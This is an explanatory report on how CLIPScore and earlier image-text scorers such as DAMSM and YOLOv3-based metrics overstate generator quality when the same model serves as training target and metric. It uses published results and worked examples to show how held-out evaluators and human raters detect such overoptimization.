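# Detecting overoptimization with held-out evaluators when CLIPScore is both training target and metric

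## CLIPScore, overoptimization and held-out evaluators

CLIPScore measures how well an image matches a piece of text by passing both through CLIP, a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021, and comparing the two outputs. It requires no human rater or reference image, so developers of text-to-image generators routinely report it as evidence that their images follow the prompts. Many also use it to improve the images, by training the generator to raise the score, steering generation with it, or producing several images and keeping the one that scores highest. Developers of text-to-audio systems do the same with CLAPScore, the counterpart for sound.

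When CLIPScore is both the training target and the metric, a high score is hard to interpret. The score may have risen because the generator got better at drawing what people ask for, or because it drifted toward features that CLIP scores too highly. The usual remedy is a held-out evaluator, meaning a second scorer or a group of human raters that played no part in producing or choosing the images.

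### From CLIP to CLIPScore

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same number of entries, so they can be compared as vectors in the same space. A natural way to compare them is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, it is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates.

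The encoders learn from pairs. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and fed them to CLIP in batches of 32,768. A batch of N pairs allows N² ways of putting an image with a text, of which N are right. Training raises the cosine of the right pairings and lowers that of the N² − N wrong ones, which is why the method goes by the name of contrastive learning. For image i, with embedding $v_i$ and texts $c_1, \dots, c_N$, the loss is

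$$-\log \frac{\exp(k \cos(v_i, c_i))}{\sum_j \exp(k \cos(v_i, c_j))}$$

where k is a multiplier that CLIP learns along with everything else. The fraction is the probability that CLIP assigns to the right text out of the whole batch. A mirror-image term does the same for each text over all the images, and the final loss averages the two.

A larger k raises the probability CLIP gives the right caption for the same lead in cosine. Suppose that, in a batch of two, an image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the other. At the starting value of k, about 14, CLIP gives the right caption a probability of 81%. At 100, the maximum Radford and colleagues allowed, the probability is 99.995%. With a large k, a small difference in cosine is therefore enough to give the right caption nearly all the probability, which probably helps explain why even good matches get cosines far below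 1.

The loss also limits what CLIP has to learn. CLIP can usually pick the caption "two dogs on a beach" out of 32,768 mostly unrelated captions by recognizing dogs and a beach, without counting the dogs. The loss doesn't penalize an image for looking unnatural, either.

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this training objective into a metric. Their problem was image captioning, where the image is given and the text is the thing to evaluate. They took a small version of CLIP known as ViT-B/32, put the words "A photo depicts" in front of each caption, and computed

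$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

The factor 2.5 is cosmetic. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine and generally saw values between about 0 and 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 stretches the scores to between 0 and 1.

Real ViT-B/32 embeddings have 512 coordinates, but this example uses two. The image embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and the caption embedding is (0.96, −0.28), both of length 1. Their cosine is 0.6 × 0.96 − 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.352, so the CLIPScore is 2.5 × 0.352 = 0.88. A caption at (0.8, −0.6) has a cosine of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 with the same image and scores 0.

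Papers on image generation often use another scale. *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (Hu, Leung and Farnia, 2025) multiplies the cosine by 100, so the first caption above would get 35.2. Two widely used generators in its comparison scored 36.10 and 35.68 on prompts about cars. When generators are less than a point apart, a small gain from exploiting CLIP can change their ranking.

CLIPScore works quite well on literal descriptions when nobody is optimizing for it. On one collection of 17,000 expert ratings of captions, it reached a rank correlation of 51.2 (out of 100) with the human grades, slightly above the best earlier metric, which needed human-written reference captions. It did badly on news photographs, where it agreed with people on 65% of caption pairs, compared with 93% for METEOR, an older word-overlap metric. The expert ratings date from 2013, years before CLIP, so no system had optimized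 the rated captions for CLIPScore. The correlation therefore does not show how well CLIPScore would measure the quality of captions from generators trained with it as a reward, a use that Hessel and colleagues suggested at the end of their paper.

CLAPScore works alike. CLAP pairs a text encoder with an audio encoder and learns from sound clips and their captions with the same symmetric loss. The version in *AudioLDM* (2023), a text-to-audio generator, learned from some 630,000 captioned clips in one large collection and about two million more from others. CLAPScore is then the cosine between the two embeddings,

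$$\text{CLAPScore}(a, t) = \frac{f_a(a) \cdot f_t(t)}{\|f_a(a)\| \, \|f_t(t)\|}$$

usually with no floor at zero and no rescaling, so that *AudioLDM 2* (2023) gives its range as −1 to 1. It remains a standard metric: *Exploring Representation Autoencoders for Text-to-Audio Generation* (2026) still measures adherence to the caption this way.

That paper also rightly names the exact CLAP checkpoint (the particular set of trained weights). Radford and colleagues alone trained eight CLIP models of different sizes and designs, and other groups have since trained many more. Two checkpoints give the same image and text different scores, so they count as different evaluators in a held-out test.

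### Four ways to raise a score

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over dozens of steps to produce an image. At each step, gradient guidance uses the scorer's gradient to nudge the half-finished image in the direction that would raise the score fastest, while the generator's weights stay fixed. Best-of-n selection is a cruder method that generates n images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

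The other two methods change the generator. One fine-tunes it by passing the scorer's gradient back through the image into the generator's weights. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced ReFL, which does this at a denoising step chosen at random from the last ten of forty. The other method, reinforcement learning, needs only the score, not its gradient. The generator produces images, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original generator.

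These methods differ in how strongly they optimize CLIPScore. Best-of-n can only return an image that the generator would already produce, even if rarely, whereas guidance and fine-tuning can produce images that the original generator would almost never make.

### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The familiar wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

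In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied language models trained against a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. A reward model is an imperfect proxy for the judgment that matters, which they call the gold standard, and optimizing too hard against it eventually hurts the true objective. They gave this effect its name in machine learning, overoptimization.

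Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define overoptimization, or "reward hacking", as the regime in which a rising proxy makes true reward strictly fall. In this report, the term also covers the milder case in which the proxy keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal. When very large errors are not too rare, optimization is more likely to find them and do harm.

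*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of artificial agents, lists four mechanisms behind the law, and two of them matter most for CLIPScore. The regressional kind comes from plain noise. If the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed error, then choosing images with high scores partly means choosing lucky errors. Gao and colleagues give the expected split (for normally distributed quality):

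$$\text{gain in quality} = \text{gain in score} \times \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

If quality and error have equal variances, an image that scores two points above average is expected to be one point better than average. The reported gain is double the real gain, but under these assumptions expected quality never falls as the score rises. One possible cause of a fall is extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leaves the range where score and quality were correlated. CLIP was trained on images from the internet, and an optimizer that follows its gradient can produce images quite unlike any of those.

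### One training curve, two explanations

In an invented training run, a developer fine-tunes a generator to raise CLIPScore and measures CLIPScore at intervals, both on the training prompts and on prompts not used in training. The developer does not measure how often people would prefer the new images to those of the original generator. The last two columns of the table give that rate in two possible scenarios.

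| Training step | CLIPScore, training prompts | CLIPScore, fresh prompts | People prefer new images (world A) | People prefer new images (world B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 60% | 58% |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 67% | 54% |
| 4,000 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 72% | 37% |
| 8,000 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 75% | 18% |

The developer should keep training in world A, but in world B the generator was best somewhere around step 1,000 and ended up much worse than it started. The CLIPScore columns are the same in both worlds, so the developer can't use them to tell which world they are in.

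The fresh prompts look as though they ought to help, since testing on unseen data is the standard protection against overfitting in machine learning. They do rule out one thing, namely that the generator has merely memorized how to score well on the training prompts. But write the score as s = q + e, true quality plus the scorer's error. The change over a training run is then

$$\Delta s = \Delta q + \Delta e$$

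and fresh prompts, however many, only give a more precise estimate of the left-hand side. If the generator has found a kind of error that works on any prompt, the error will be there on the new prompts too.

Radford and colleagues found that CLIP learns to read text in images as a by-product of its training. If a generator learned to write the prompt in a corner of the image, and CLIP scored that highly, this would also work on prompts the generator had never seen, because it exploits CLIP rather than any particular prompt.

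The developer needs a second measurement with a different error, s′ = q + e′. If training against the first scorer doesn't change e′, then the change in s′ estimates the change in q, up to a difference in scale. This condition can fail because the two evaluators may share errors. Still, if s rises while s′ stays flat or falls, the developer has a warning that s alone could not provide.

For this to work, the second evaluator must not be used at any stage of training or model selection. A developer who saves twenty checkpoints during training and publishes the one with the best s′ has run best-of-20 selection on s′, which makes s′ a target too.

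### Other embedding models

The held-out evaluator that takes the least compute is another CLIP checkpoint, or another model of the same type. Hessel and colleagues scored about 4,000 image–caption pairs a minute on a single consumer graphics card. Such an evaluator also measures nearly the same thing as the target, so the comparison is easy to interpret. If one CLIP model's scores for text–image match rise a lot and another's don't rise, much of the gain probably comes from the first model's peculiarities.

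The drawback of using a second CLIP model as the evaluator is that CLIP models tend to share the same weaknesses. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave scorers one image and two descriptions, one right and one wrong, and counted how often the right one scored higher. Guessing would get 50%. CLIP scored 89.9% when the wrong description contained an extra object or attribute, but 48.9% on a test of where objects are placed and 57.8% on one of two counting tests. If training made a generator worse at spatial relations, a second CLIP model's score would hardly show it.

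### Preference scores and question-answering judges

A preference score comes from a model trained on human choices between images. Three of these models recur in this literature, and all began as general image–text models.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built PickScore in *Pick-a-Pic* by fine-tuning CLIP-H, a large CLIP model, on about 584,000 examples from a web app where people typed prompts and chose between two images. The score is still the product of a text embedding and an image embedding, but the loss is new. A softmax over the two images' scores predicts the probability that the user prefers each, and training moves this prediction toward the actual choice. HPSv2, from *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), starts from a CLIP model of the same size and uses the same kind of loss, with choices by paid annotators over images from a wider range of generators.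 ImageReward, which Xu and colleagues introduced along with ReFL, starts from BLIP, another image–text model, and lets image and text features interact before a small network produces the score. They fitted it to about 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators.

Wu and colleagues tested all three scorers on two sets of human choices, one from the ImageReward project and one from their own. The figures are the percentage of choices each scorer predicted correctly.

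| Scorer | Starting model | ImageReward test set | HPSv2 test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | – | 57.1 | 65.1 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 65.1 | 74.0 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 62.9 | 79.8 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 65.7 | 83.3 |
| One person predicting another | – | 65.3 | 78.1 |

The preference scores predict human choices clearly better than plain CLIP does, and the best of them do it about as well as another person would. Kirstain and colleagues report that PickScore beat human experts on their own data, 70.5% to 68.0%. But their experts were friends and colleagues who knew nothing of what the user had in mind, so a fair reading is that PickScore guesses a user's taste better than an outsider does.

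Preference scores take about as little compute to run as CLIP; the expense was in collecting the human choices they are trained on. They measure a mix of prompt fit and attractiveness, because a person may pick an image for either reason and the training data do not record which. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often scores the more attractive image higher, sometimes even when it is less faithful to the prompt. In tests by Su and colleagues, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward all scored between 50% and 52% on the positions of objects, which is about chance. A generator trained on CLIPScore could therefore raise all three scores by making prettier images without following prompts any better.

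A question-answering judge comes closer to checking directly whether an image matches its prompt. The judge is a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. Su and colleagues asked one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image was a good image of the prompt, and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. The model got 97.0% on object positions but only 56.6% on human preferences, about the same as plain CLIP. HPSv3, a preference score that other researchers later trained from this model, did about ten points better on preferences and eleven worse on positions. The two abilities seem to trade off, at least under ordinary preference training, so it matters which kind of judge a paper uses as its check.

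These judges take more compute to run. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has about seven billion parameters, roughly eighty times as many as the image encoder that Hessel and colleagues used, but running it is still far cheaper than hiring people. *AQAScore* (2026) applies the same idea to sound, using a model that answers questions about an audio clip.

### Human raters

All the other evaluators try to approximate human judgment, which is slow and expensive to collect. Xu and colleagues took two months to collect their 137,000 comparisons. Wu and colleagues employed 57 people, paying annotators 20 yuan an hour and those who checked their work 25. They hired only 61% of applicants, after a trial in which each ranked 300 groups of images. Gao and colleagues found human labels too expensive for their purposes and used a large reward model in place of human labelers.

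People also disagree, especially when the images are close in quality. In the data of Wu and colleagues, annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% when comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. A test for overoptimization usually compares a generator with a slightly retrained copy of itself, which is the hard case. With 400 independent comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is 2.5 percentage points, so a true preference of 55% would be only just distinguishable from chance.

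A win rate also depends on what annotators are asked to judge. Wu and colleagues told theirs to consider fit to the prompt and image quality together in one ranking. Xu and colleagues had theirs rate each image's text alignment, fidelity and harmlessness separately before ranking, which takes longer. The separate ratings are useful for a generator trained on CLIPScore because its images may match the text better after training but look worse, and a single overall preference cannot distinguish that from no change.

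## Image generators that outscored real photographs on their own training metric

Researchers were training and testing image generators on the same image–text scorer, DAMSM, several years before CLIP. DAMSM scored generated images higher than real photographs, which made the overoptimization unusually easy to notice.

Most of the generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real ones. This trains the generator to make realistic images but gives it only a weak signal about whether they fit the caption.

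### DAMSM as loss and metric

*AttnGAN* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced DAMSM (Deep Attentional Multimodal Similarity Model) to strengthen that signal. Like CLIP, DAMSM has an image encoder and a text encoder, but it was trained on far less data. One version was trained on about 80,000 photographs of everyday scenes from MS-COCO, and another on 8,855 photographs of birds from CUB.

DAMSM compares an image with a caption in two ways. One is the cosine between a vector for the whole image and a vector for the whole sentence. The other goes word by word. DAMSM divides the image into 289 regions and, for each word i, blends the regions most related to it into a vector $c_i$. If $e_i$ is the word's own vector, the matching score is

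$$R = \frac{1}{\gamma} \log \sum_i \exp(\gamma \cos(c_i, e_i))$$

with γ = 5. A word with a cosine of 0.9 adds about 20 times as much to the sum as a word with a cosine of 0.3, so an image can score well by matching a few words very closely.

Xu and colleagues first trained DAMSM on real pairs, with a contrastive loss of the same form as CLIP's. They then used that loss to train the generator, which minimized

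$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda L_{\text{DAMSM}}$$

where λ sets how much the match to the caption counts.

They also needed a way to measure that match. The usual metric, Inception Score, rewards images in which a classifier recognizes distinct and varied objects, and ignores the caption. So they borrowed R-Precision from information retrieval, where it is the share of relevant documents among the top R results for a query with R relevant documents. Here the query is a generated image and R is 1:

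1. The generator draws an image from a caption that was not in its training data.
2. DAMSM's image encoder turns the image into a vector.
3. DAMSM's text encoder does the same for 100 captions, namely the true one and 99 random mismatches.
4. The image counts as a success if the true caption has the highest cosine with it.

The score is the percentage of successes over 30,000 images. Guessing would get 1%.

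The same model therefore supplied both the target and the metric. On the bird images, R-Precision rose steeply with λ:

| Weight of the DAMSM loss (λ) | Inception Score | R-Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.19 | 16.55 |
| 1 | 4.35 | 34.96 |
| 5 | 4.35 | 58.65 |
| 10 | 4.29 | 63.87 |

Xu and colleagues concluded that a larger weight λ, within limits, gives images that fit their captions better. Between λ = 1 and λ = 10, R-Precision rose by 29 points while Inception Score stayed about level. Some of that gain was probably real, but neither metric measures how much of it a person would have noticed. The team chose λ by raising it until Inception Score began to drop on validation data. This was a sensible way to avoid ugly images, but it did not protect against images that fit DAMSM better than they fit the caption.

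Later generators, including DM-GAN and ControlGAN (*Controllable Text-to-Image Generation*, 2019), were also trained against the model used to score them. *Object-driven Text-to-Image Synthesis via Adversarial Training* (2019) gave an early warning that R-Precision can capture only what its retrieval model captures.

### Scores above real photographs

Hinz, Heinrich and Wermter (2019), in *Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis*, also ran the test on real MS-COCO photographs. The photographs scored 68.58, below AttnGAN at 83.80 and DM-GAN at 91.87, although both generators' images were easy to tell from photographs. Dinh, Nguyen and Hua (2021), in *TISE*, found the same thing with newer generators. Real photographs scored 67.35, against 92.23 for DM-GAN, 93.59 for CPGAN and 96.39 for AttnGAN++, the paper's improved version of AttnGAN. When 40 people rated images for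 plausibility and naturalness, the photographs scored 99.82 out of 100 and AttnGAN++ scored 45.01.

Hinz and colleagues suspected overfitting to the shared encoders. They observed that generated images tended to be very white when the caption mentioned snow, very blue when it mentioned a beach and very green when it mentioned grass. A mostly white image may match the word "snow" better than a real photograph of a skier, where the skier covers part of the snow. This match is usually enough for the correct caption to outrank 99 random ones about subjects such as giraffes and bedrooms.

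A score above real photographs does not prove overoptimization, though. A photograph contains things its caption leaves out, so an image showing only what the caption mentions could match the caption better. *Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning for Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), which introduced a generator called XMC-GAN, gives a possible example. It computed R-Precision with encoders trained on a separate collection of captioned images, which had played no part in training XMC-GAN. XMC-GAN still scored slightly higher than the photographs, 71.00 to 69.36.

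The other generators' scores under the new encoders are the stronger evidence. OP-GAN, which Hinz and colleagues had trained with DAMSM, scored 89.01 with DAMSM but only 49.80 with the new encoders. The photographs' score barely changed, from 68.58 to 69.36.

### An object detector in the same double role

Hinz and colleagues proposed a replacement metric, Semantic Object Accuracy (SOA). For each of the 80 object types labeled in MS-COCO, they collected captions that mention the object, generated images from them, and ran the object detector YOLOv3 on the images. The main version of the score, SOA-C, is the percentage of images in which the detector finds the object, averaged over the object types. Real photographs scored 74.97, and the best generator scored 35.85. In a study with 200 participants, the SOA-C ranking of five generators matched the participants' ranking, whereas R-Precision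 swapped the top two.

They argued that generators could not easily overfit to SOA because the detector was not part of the training loop. Two months later, *CPGAN* (Liang, Pei and Lu, 2019) made it part of the loop. It used YOLOv3, trained on the same photographs, to pick out 36 regions of each generated image, and fed their features into a DAMSM-style matching loss. The loss did not check whether the detector recognized the right object, but CPGAN still reached an SOA-C of 77.02, higher than the score for real photographs.

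Dinh and colleagues then replaced YOLOv3 with another detector, Mask R-CNN:

| Images | SOA-C with YOLOv3 | SOA-C with Mask R-CNN | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | 25.88 | 47.26 | +21.38 |
| DM-GAN | 33.44 | 55.40 | +21.96 |
| AttnGAN++ | 48.33 | 67.52 | +19.19 |
| CPGAN | 77.02 | 82.25 | +5.23 |
| Real photographs | 74.97 | 89.98 | +15.01 |

Mask R-CNN detects more objects than YOLOv3 in every set of images, but CPGAN's score rose far less than the others, which put it back below the photographs. One would expect this if part of its original score came from features specific to YOLOv3.

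The new detector may not have removed all of the error, since CPGAN still led the other generators by a wide margin. In the XMC-GAN study, annotators ranked images from four generators on 1,000 captions by how well they fit the text. They put XMC-GAN first 74.1% of the time and OP-GAN 9.7%. CPGAN came behind both, even though its SOA-C was more than twice OP-GAN's. Hinz and colleagues had noticed that YOLOv3 classified blobs with zebra stripes as zebras, and they thought most detectors of its kind relied on texture in this way. If Mask R-CNN does too, it would also score such blobs too highly.

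### Replacing DAMSM with CLIP

CLIP offered an obvious substitute for DAMSM, since none of these generators had trained on it. Dinh and colleagues kept the R-Precision procedure and changed only the encoders:

| Images (MS-COCO) | R-Precision with DAMSM | R-Precision with CLIP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 67.35 | 83.65 | +16.30 |
| AttnGAN++ | 96.39 | 73.37 | −23.02 |
| CPGAN | 93.59 | 70.36 | −23.23 |
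| DM-GAN | 92.23 | 65.91 | −26.32 |
| AttnGAN | 83.76 | 50.92 | −32.84 |

The photographs moved from last place to first. The four generators stayed in the same order, which was also the order in the human ratings. DAMSM had inflated all their scores, so the comparison among them survived better than the comparison with reality. (Dinh and colleagues also tested StackGAN, which predates DAMSM, and it too beat the photographs on DAMSM, with 72.03. But they report two very different CLIP scores for it, 38.46 and 9.10, so I would not put much weight on it.)

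Another possible explanation for this table is that CLIP, which learned mostly from real images, recognizes the content of photographs more easily than that of any GAN's output. Ruling this out would require adding a generator that never trained on DAMSM to the comparison.

Park, Azadi and colleagues (2021) introduced a new metric, CLIP-R-Precision, in *Benchmark for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* and applied it to DM-GAN, ControlGAN and DF-GAN, which is trained without DAMSM. They were mainly interested in unfamiliar combinations such as "purple bill", so they made versions of the bird dataset and a flower dataset that withhold some adjective-noun pairings from training. Each cell below gives R-Precision on test captions with familiar pairings, first with DAMSM and then with CLIP, which they had fine-tuned on the bird or flower images.

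| Dataset | DM-GAN | ControlGAN | DF-GAN (no DAMSM in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-CUB Color | 64.59 → 53.52 | 56.35 → 39.48 | 32.83 → 29.12 |
| C-CUB Shape | 65.52 → 56.77 | 56.07 → 38.08 | 28.67 → 26.32 |
| C-Flowers Color | 63.42 → 52.03 | 49.90 → 39.28 | 42.92 → 40.90 |
| C-Flowers Shape | 61.19 → 49.07 | 56.06 → 33.18 | 41.52 → 43.54 |

DM-GAN's score might have fallen from 64.59 to 53.52 only because CLIP finds the right caption less often than DAMSM does, whatever the image. DF-GAN was not trained on DAMSM, so its drop shows roughly how much the change of scorer matters by itself. On C-CUB Color, DF-GAN lost 3.7 points, DM-GAN lost 11.1 and ControlGAN lost 16.9. If the change of scorer alone lowers every generator's score by 3.7 points, fitting DAMSM accounts for about 7 of the points DM-GAN lost and 13 of those ControlGAN lost.

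This subtraction is rough because DF-GAN's score started much lower and had less room to fall. DF-GAN lost 11% of its score on C-CUB Color, compared with 17% for DM-GAN and 30% for ControlGAN, so the evidence against DM-GAN on that dataset is fairly modest. But the pattern repeats on all four datasets, and DF-GAN's score rose on C-Flowers Shape. DF-GAN also has a different architecture from the others, so a cleaner experiment would train one generator with and without the DAMSM loss and score both versions with CLIP.

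The choice of scorer sometimes changed which generator won. On both flower datasets, ControlGAN beat DF-GAN under DAMSM but lost to it under CLIP. On the bird dataset, *DSE-GAN* (2022), which also used a fine-tuned CLIP, reported a lower score for AttnGAN (21.65) than for DF-GAN (25.89), while Dinh and colleagues, using DAMSM, reported a much higher score for AttnGAN (65.30) than for DF-GAN (42.95).

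DM-GAN, however, kept a clear lead over DF-GAN in nearly all of these comparisons when scored with CLIP. Park and colleagues concluded that training on DAMSM generally improves the match to the caption, but that DAMSM overstates the improvement.

### Agreement with people

An independent scorer can still be inaccurate, so Park and colleagues also compared both scorers with human judgments. They showed workers two captions that differed by about one adjective, along with an image that DM-GAN had generated from one of them. Five workers chose the caption that matched the image better or said that the two matched about equally. A caption's human score was the fraction of the five workers who chose it.

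Park and colleagues then computed three measures of agreement with the human scores. Consensus is how often the scorer and the workers preferred the same caption. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only their rank order. Each cell gives the figures for DAMSM, CLIP, and one worker compared with the average of the other four.

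| Dataset | Consensus (%) | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-CUB Color | 54.9 / 56.4 / 81.7 | 0.05 / 0.08 / 0.59 | 0.12 / 0.13 / 0.59 |
| C-CUB Shape | 52.7 / 52.2 / 70.0 | 0.12 / 0.09 / 0.39 | 0.02 / 0.08 / 0.40 |
| C-Flowers Color | 52.3 / 65.3 / 80.5 | −0.05 / 0.28 / 0.59 | 0.05 / 0.32 / 0.59 |
| C-Flowers Shape | 48.0 / 52.0 / 68.8 | −0.04 / 0.09 / 0.37 | 0.09 / 0.07 / 0.37 |

CLIP is ahead of DAMSM in nine of the twelve comparisons, but behind on C-CUB Shape by consensus and Pearson, and on C-Flowers Shape by Spearman. Most of the differences are too small to interpret, because with about 200 images per dataset, the standard error of a consensus figure is around 3.5 points. Only the 13-point lead on flower colors stands out. Both scorers are also far below an individual worker. Park and colleagues took the results as support for CLIP, but acknowledged that both metrics were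 far from perfect.

The task was hard for CLIP because telling a long beak from a short one takes more precision than telling apart different kinds of objects. It was also hard for DAMSM because every image came from a generator trained to score well on it. These results can't show how much of DAMSM's difficulty came from that training and how much from its original weakness with adjectives. They do suggest that CLIP's main advantage in 2021 was its independence from the generators' training, more than any great skill at judging individual images.

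The old practice continued in *Fine-grained Cross-modal Fusion based Refinement for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023), which followed AttnGAN's R-Precision procedure. A survey published the next year, *Automatic Scene Generation* (2024), listed CLIP-R-Precision among the field's metrics. CLIP served as the independent evaluator in this dispute, but it could do so only until developers began optimizing generators against it.

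## CLIP guidance judged by a second CLIP model and by people

CLIP stopped being an independent evaluator during 2021, when programmers began using its gradient to steer image generators toward a prompt. That December, *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) steered a generator with one CLIP model and scored the images with another. It also asked people to compare these images with ones from the same generator steered without CLIP. The second CLIP model gave higher scores to the CLIP-steered images, but people preferred the ones steered without CLIP.

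### Two kinds of guidance

GLIDE consists of a diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters, which draws a 64 × 64 pixel image from a caption, and a smaller model that enlarges it to 256 × 256. At each step, the first model takes a noisy image $x_t$ and the caption c, and predicts the mean μ and variance Σ of a slightly cleaner image. CLIP guidance shifts the mean:

$$\hat{\mu}(x_t|c) = \mu(x_t|c) + s \, \Sigma(x_t|c) \, \nabla_{x_t} \big( f(x_t) \cdot g(c) \big)$$

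Here $f(x_t)$ and $g(c)$ are CLIP's embeddings of the noisy image and the caption, and the gradient of their dot product points toward a higher CLIP score. The guidance scale s sets how far to move in that direction, and s = 0 means no guidance.

The alternative, classifier-free guidance, needs no scorer. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, had the generator make two predictions at each step, one with a label for the image and one without. (They had presented the method at a workshop in 2021, before GLIDE.) With captions in place of labels, the formula is

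$$\hat{\epsilon}(x_t|c) = \epsilon(x_t|\emptyset) + s \, \big( \epsilon(x_t|c) - \epsilon(x_t|\emptyset) \big)$$

where ε is the noise that the generator predicts in the image and ∅ is an empty caption. The difference in brackets is the effect of the caption on the prediction, and s exaggerates it. Suppose the generator predicts noise of 0.5 at some pixel without the caption and 0.3 with it. At s = 1 the formula gives 0.3, the ordinary prediction, and at s = 3 it gives 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = −0.1. Nichol and colleagues prepared GLIDE for this by replacing 20% of the captions with empty ones in a further round of training.

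Classifier guidance, an earlier method, uses the gradient of an image classifier in the same way that CLIP guidance uses CLIP's. Ho and Salimans avoided a separate scorer because this resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an image to make a network misread it. They suggested that classifier guidance may have done well on classifier-based metrics such as Inception Score simply because it was fooling classifiers. Classifier-free guidance follows no classifier's gradient, so this explanation can't apply to it, which makes it a useful comparison for CLIP guidance.

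### The guidance model and the metric model

The two CLIP models differed in several ways:

| | CLIP model for guidance | CLIP model for the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | ViT-L | ViT-B/16 (smaller) |
| Training images | With added noise, 64 × 64 pixels | Without added noise |
| Training data | Half from CLIP's original dataset, half from that of DALL-E (an earlier OpenAI generator), then a broader set of internet images | CLIP's original dataset |

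Nichol and colleagues trained the guidance model on noisy images because it had to score half-finished ones. They suspected that a public CLIP model would give worse gradients because it had never seen such images in training. In a side comparison, a noise-trained CLIP model produced images at least as good as those from a popular program that used a public CLIP model with several extra tricks. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) later found that off-the-shelf classifiers are more prone to adversarial gradients than noise-trained ones. GLIDE's use of a noise-trained model therefore made it a fair test of CLIP guidance.

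The metric model was only partly held out, because it had its own weights but its training data overlapped with the guidance model's, and both were trained with the same contrastive objective.

For the automatic test, Nichol and colleagues generated 30,000 images at 64 × 64 from MS-COCO captions and varied the guidance scale. They plotted CLIPScore against FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which measures how much the generated images as a group differ from real photographs (lower is better). Stronger guidance generally raises CLIPScore but worsens FID. CLIP guidance raised CLIPScore much more than classifier-free guidance did. On the plots that did not involve CLIP, such as Inception Score against FID, classifier-free guidance was as good or better nearly everywhere.

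### What people preferred

Nichol and colleagues used human ratings to find the best scale for each method, which was 2.0 for CLIP guidance and 3.0 for classifier-free guidance. They then showed people pairs of 256 × 256 images and asked which matched the caption better or which looked more photorealistic. They collected 1,000 comparisons for each question and counted a tie as half a win for each side.

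They reported the results as Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players:

| Method | Caption match | Photorealism |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −106.2 | −88.6 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |

Only the differences matter. If method A is d points ahead of method B, its expected win rate is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Classifier-free guidance is 81.6 points ahead of CLIP guidance on caption match, a win rate of 61.5%, and 155.9 points ahead on photorealism, a win rate of 71%. A tie counts as half a win for each method, so the 61.5% includes half of any ties as well as the answers that favored classifier-free guidance. If 40% of the answers had been ties, for example, 41.5% would have favored classifier-free guidance and 18.5% would have favored CLIP guidance.

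Still, CLIP guidance had an expected win rate of 69% against no guidance on caption match, so part of the rise in CLIPScore reflected a real improvement. On photorealism its expected win rate was 52%, too close to chance to show a clear benefit. People chose the guidance scale of 2.0. A developer who chose it by CLIPScore would probably have picked a higher scale, and CLIP guidance might then have done worse in these comparisons.

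We can't determine from this experiment how much CLIPScore overstated the improvement. The metric model scored small images over a range of guidance scales, while people saw images enlarged to 256 × 256 at one guidance scale per method. The enlarging model also takes the caption as input, so it may have changed how well some images matched their captions. Scoring the enlarged images with ViT-B/16 would have made the comparison cleaner. Even so, the metric model's scores and people's judgments favored different methods for following captions, and the difference in resolution seems unlikely to explain that.

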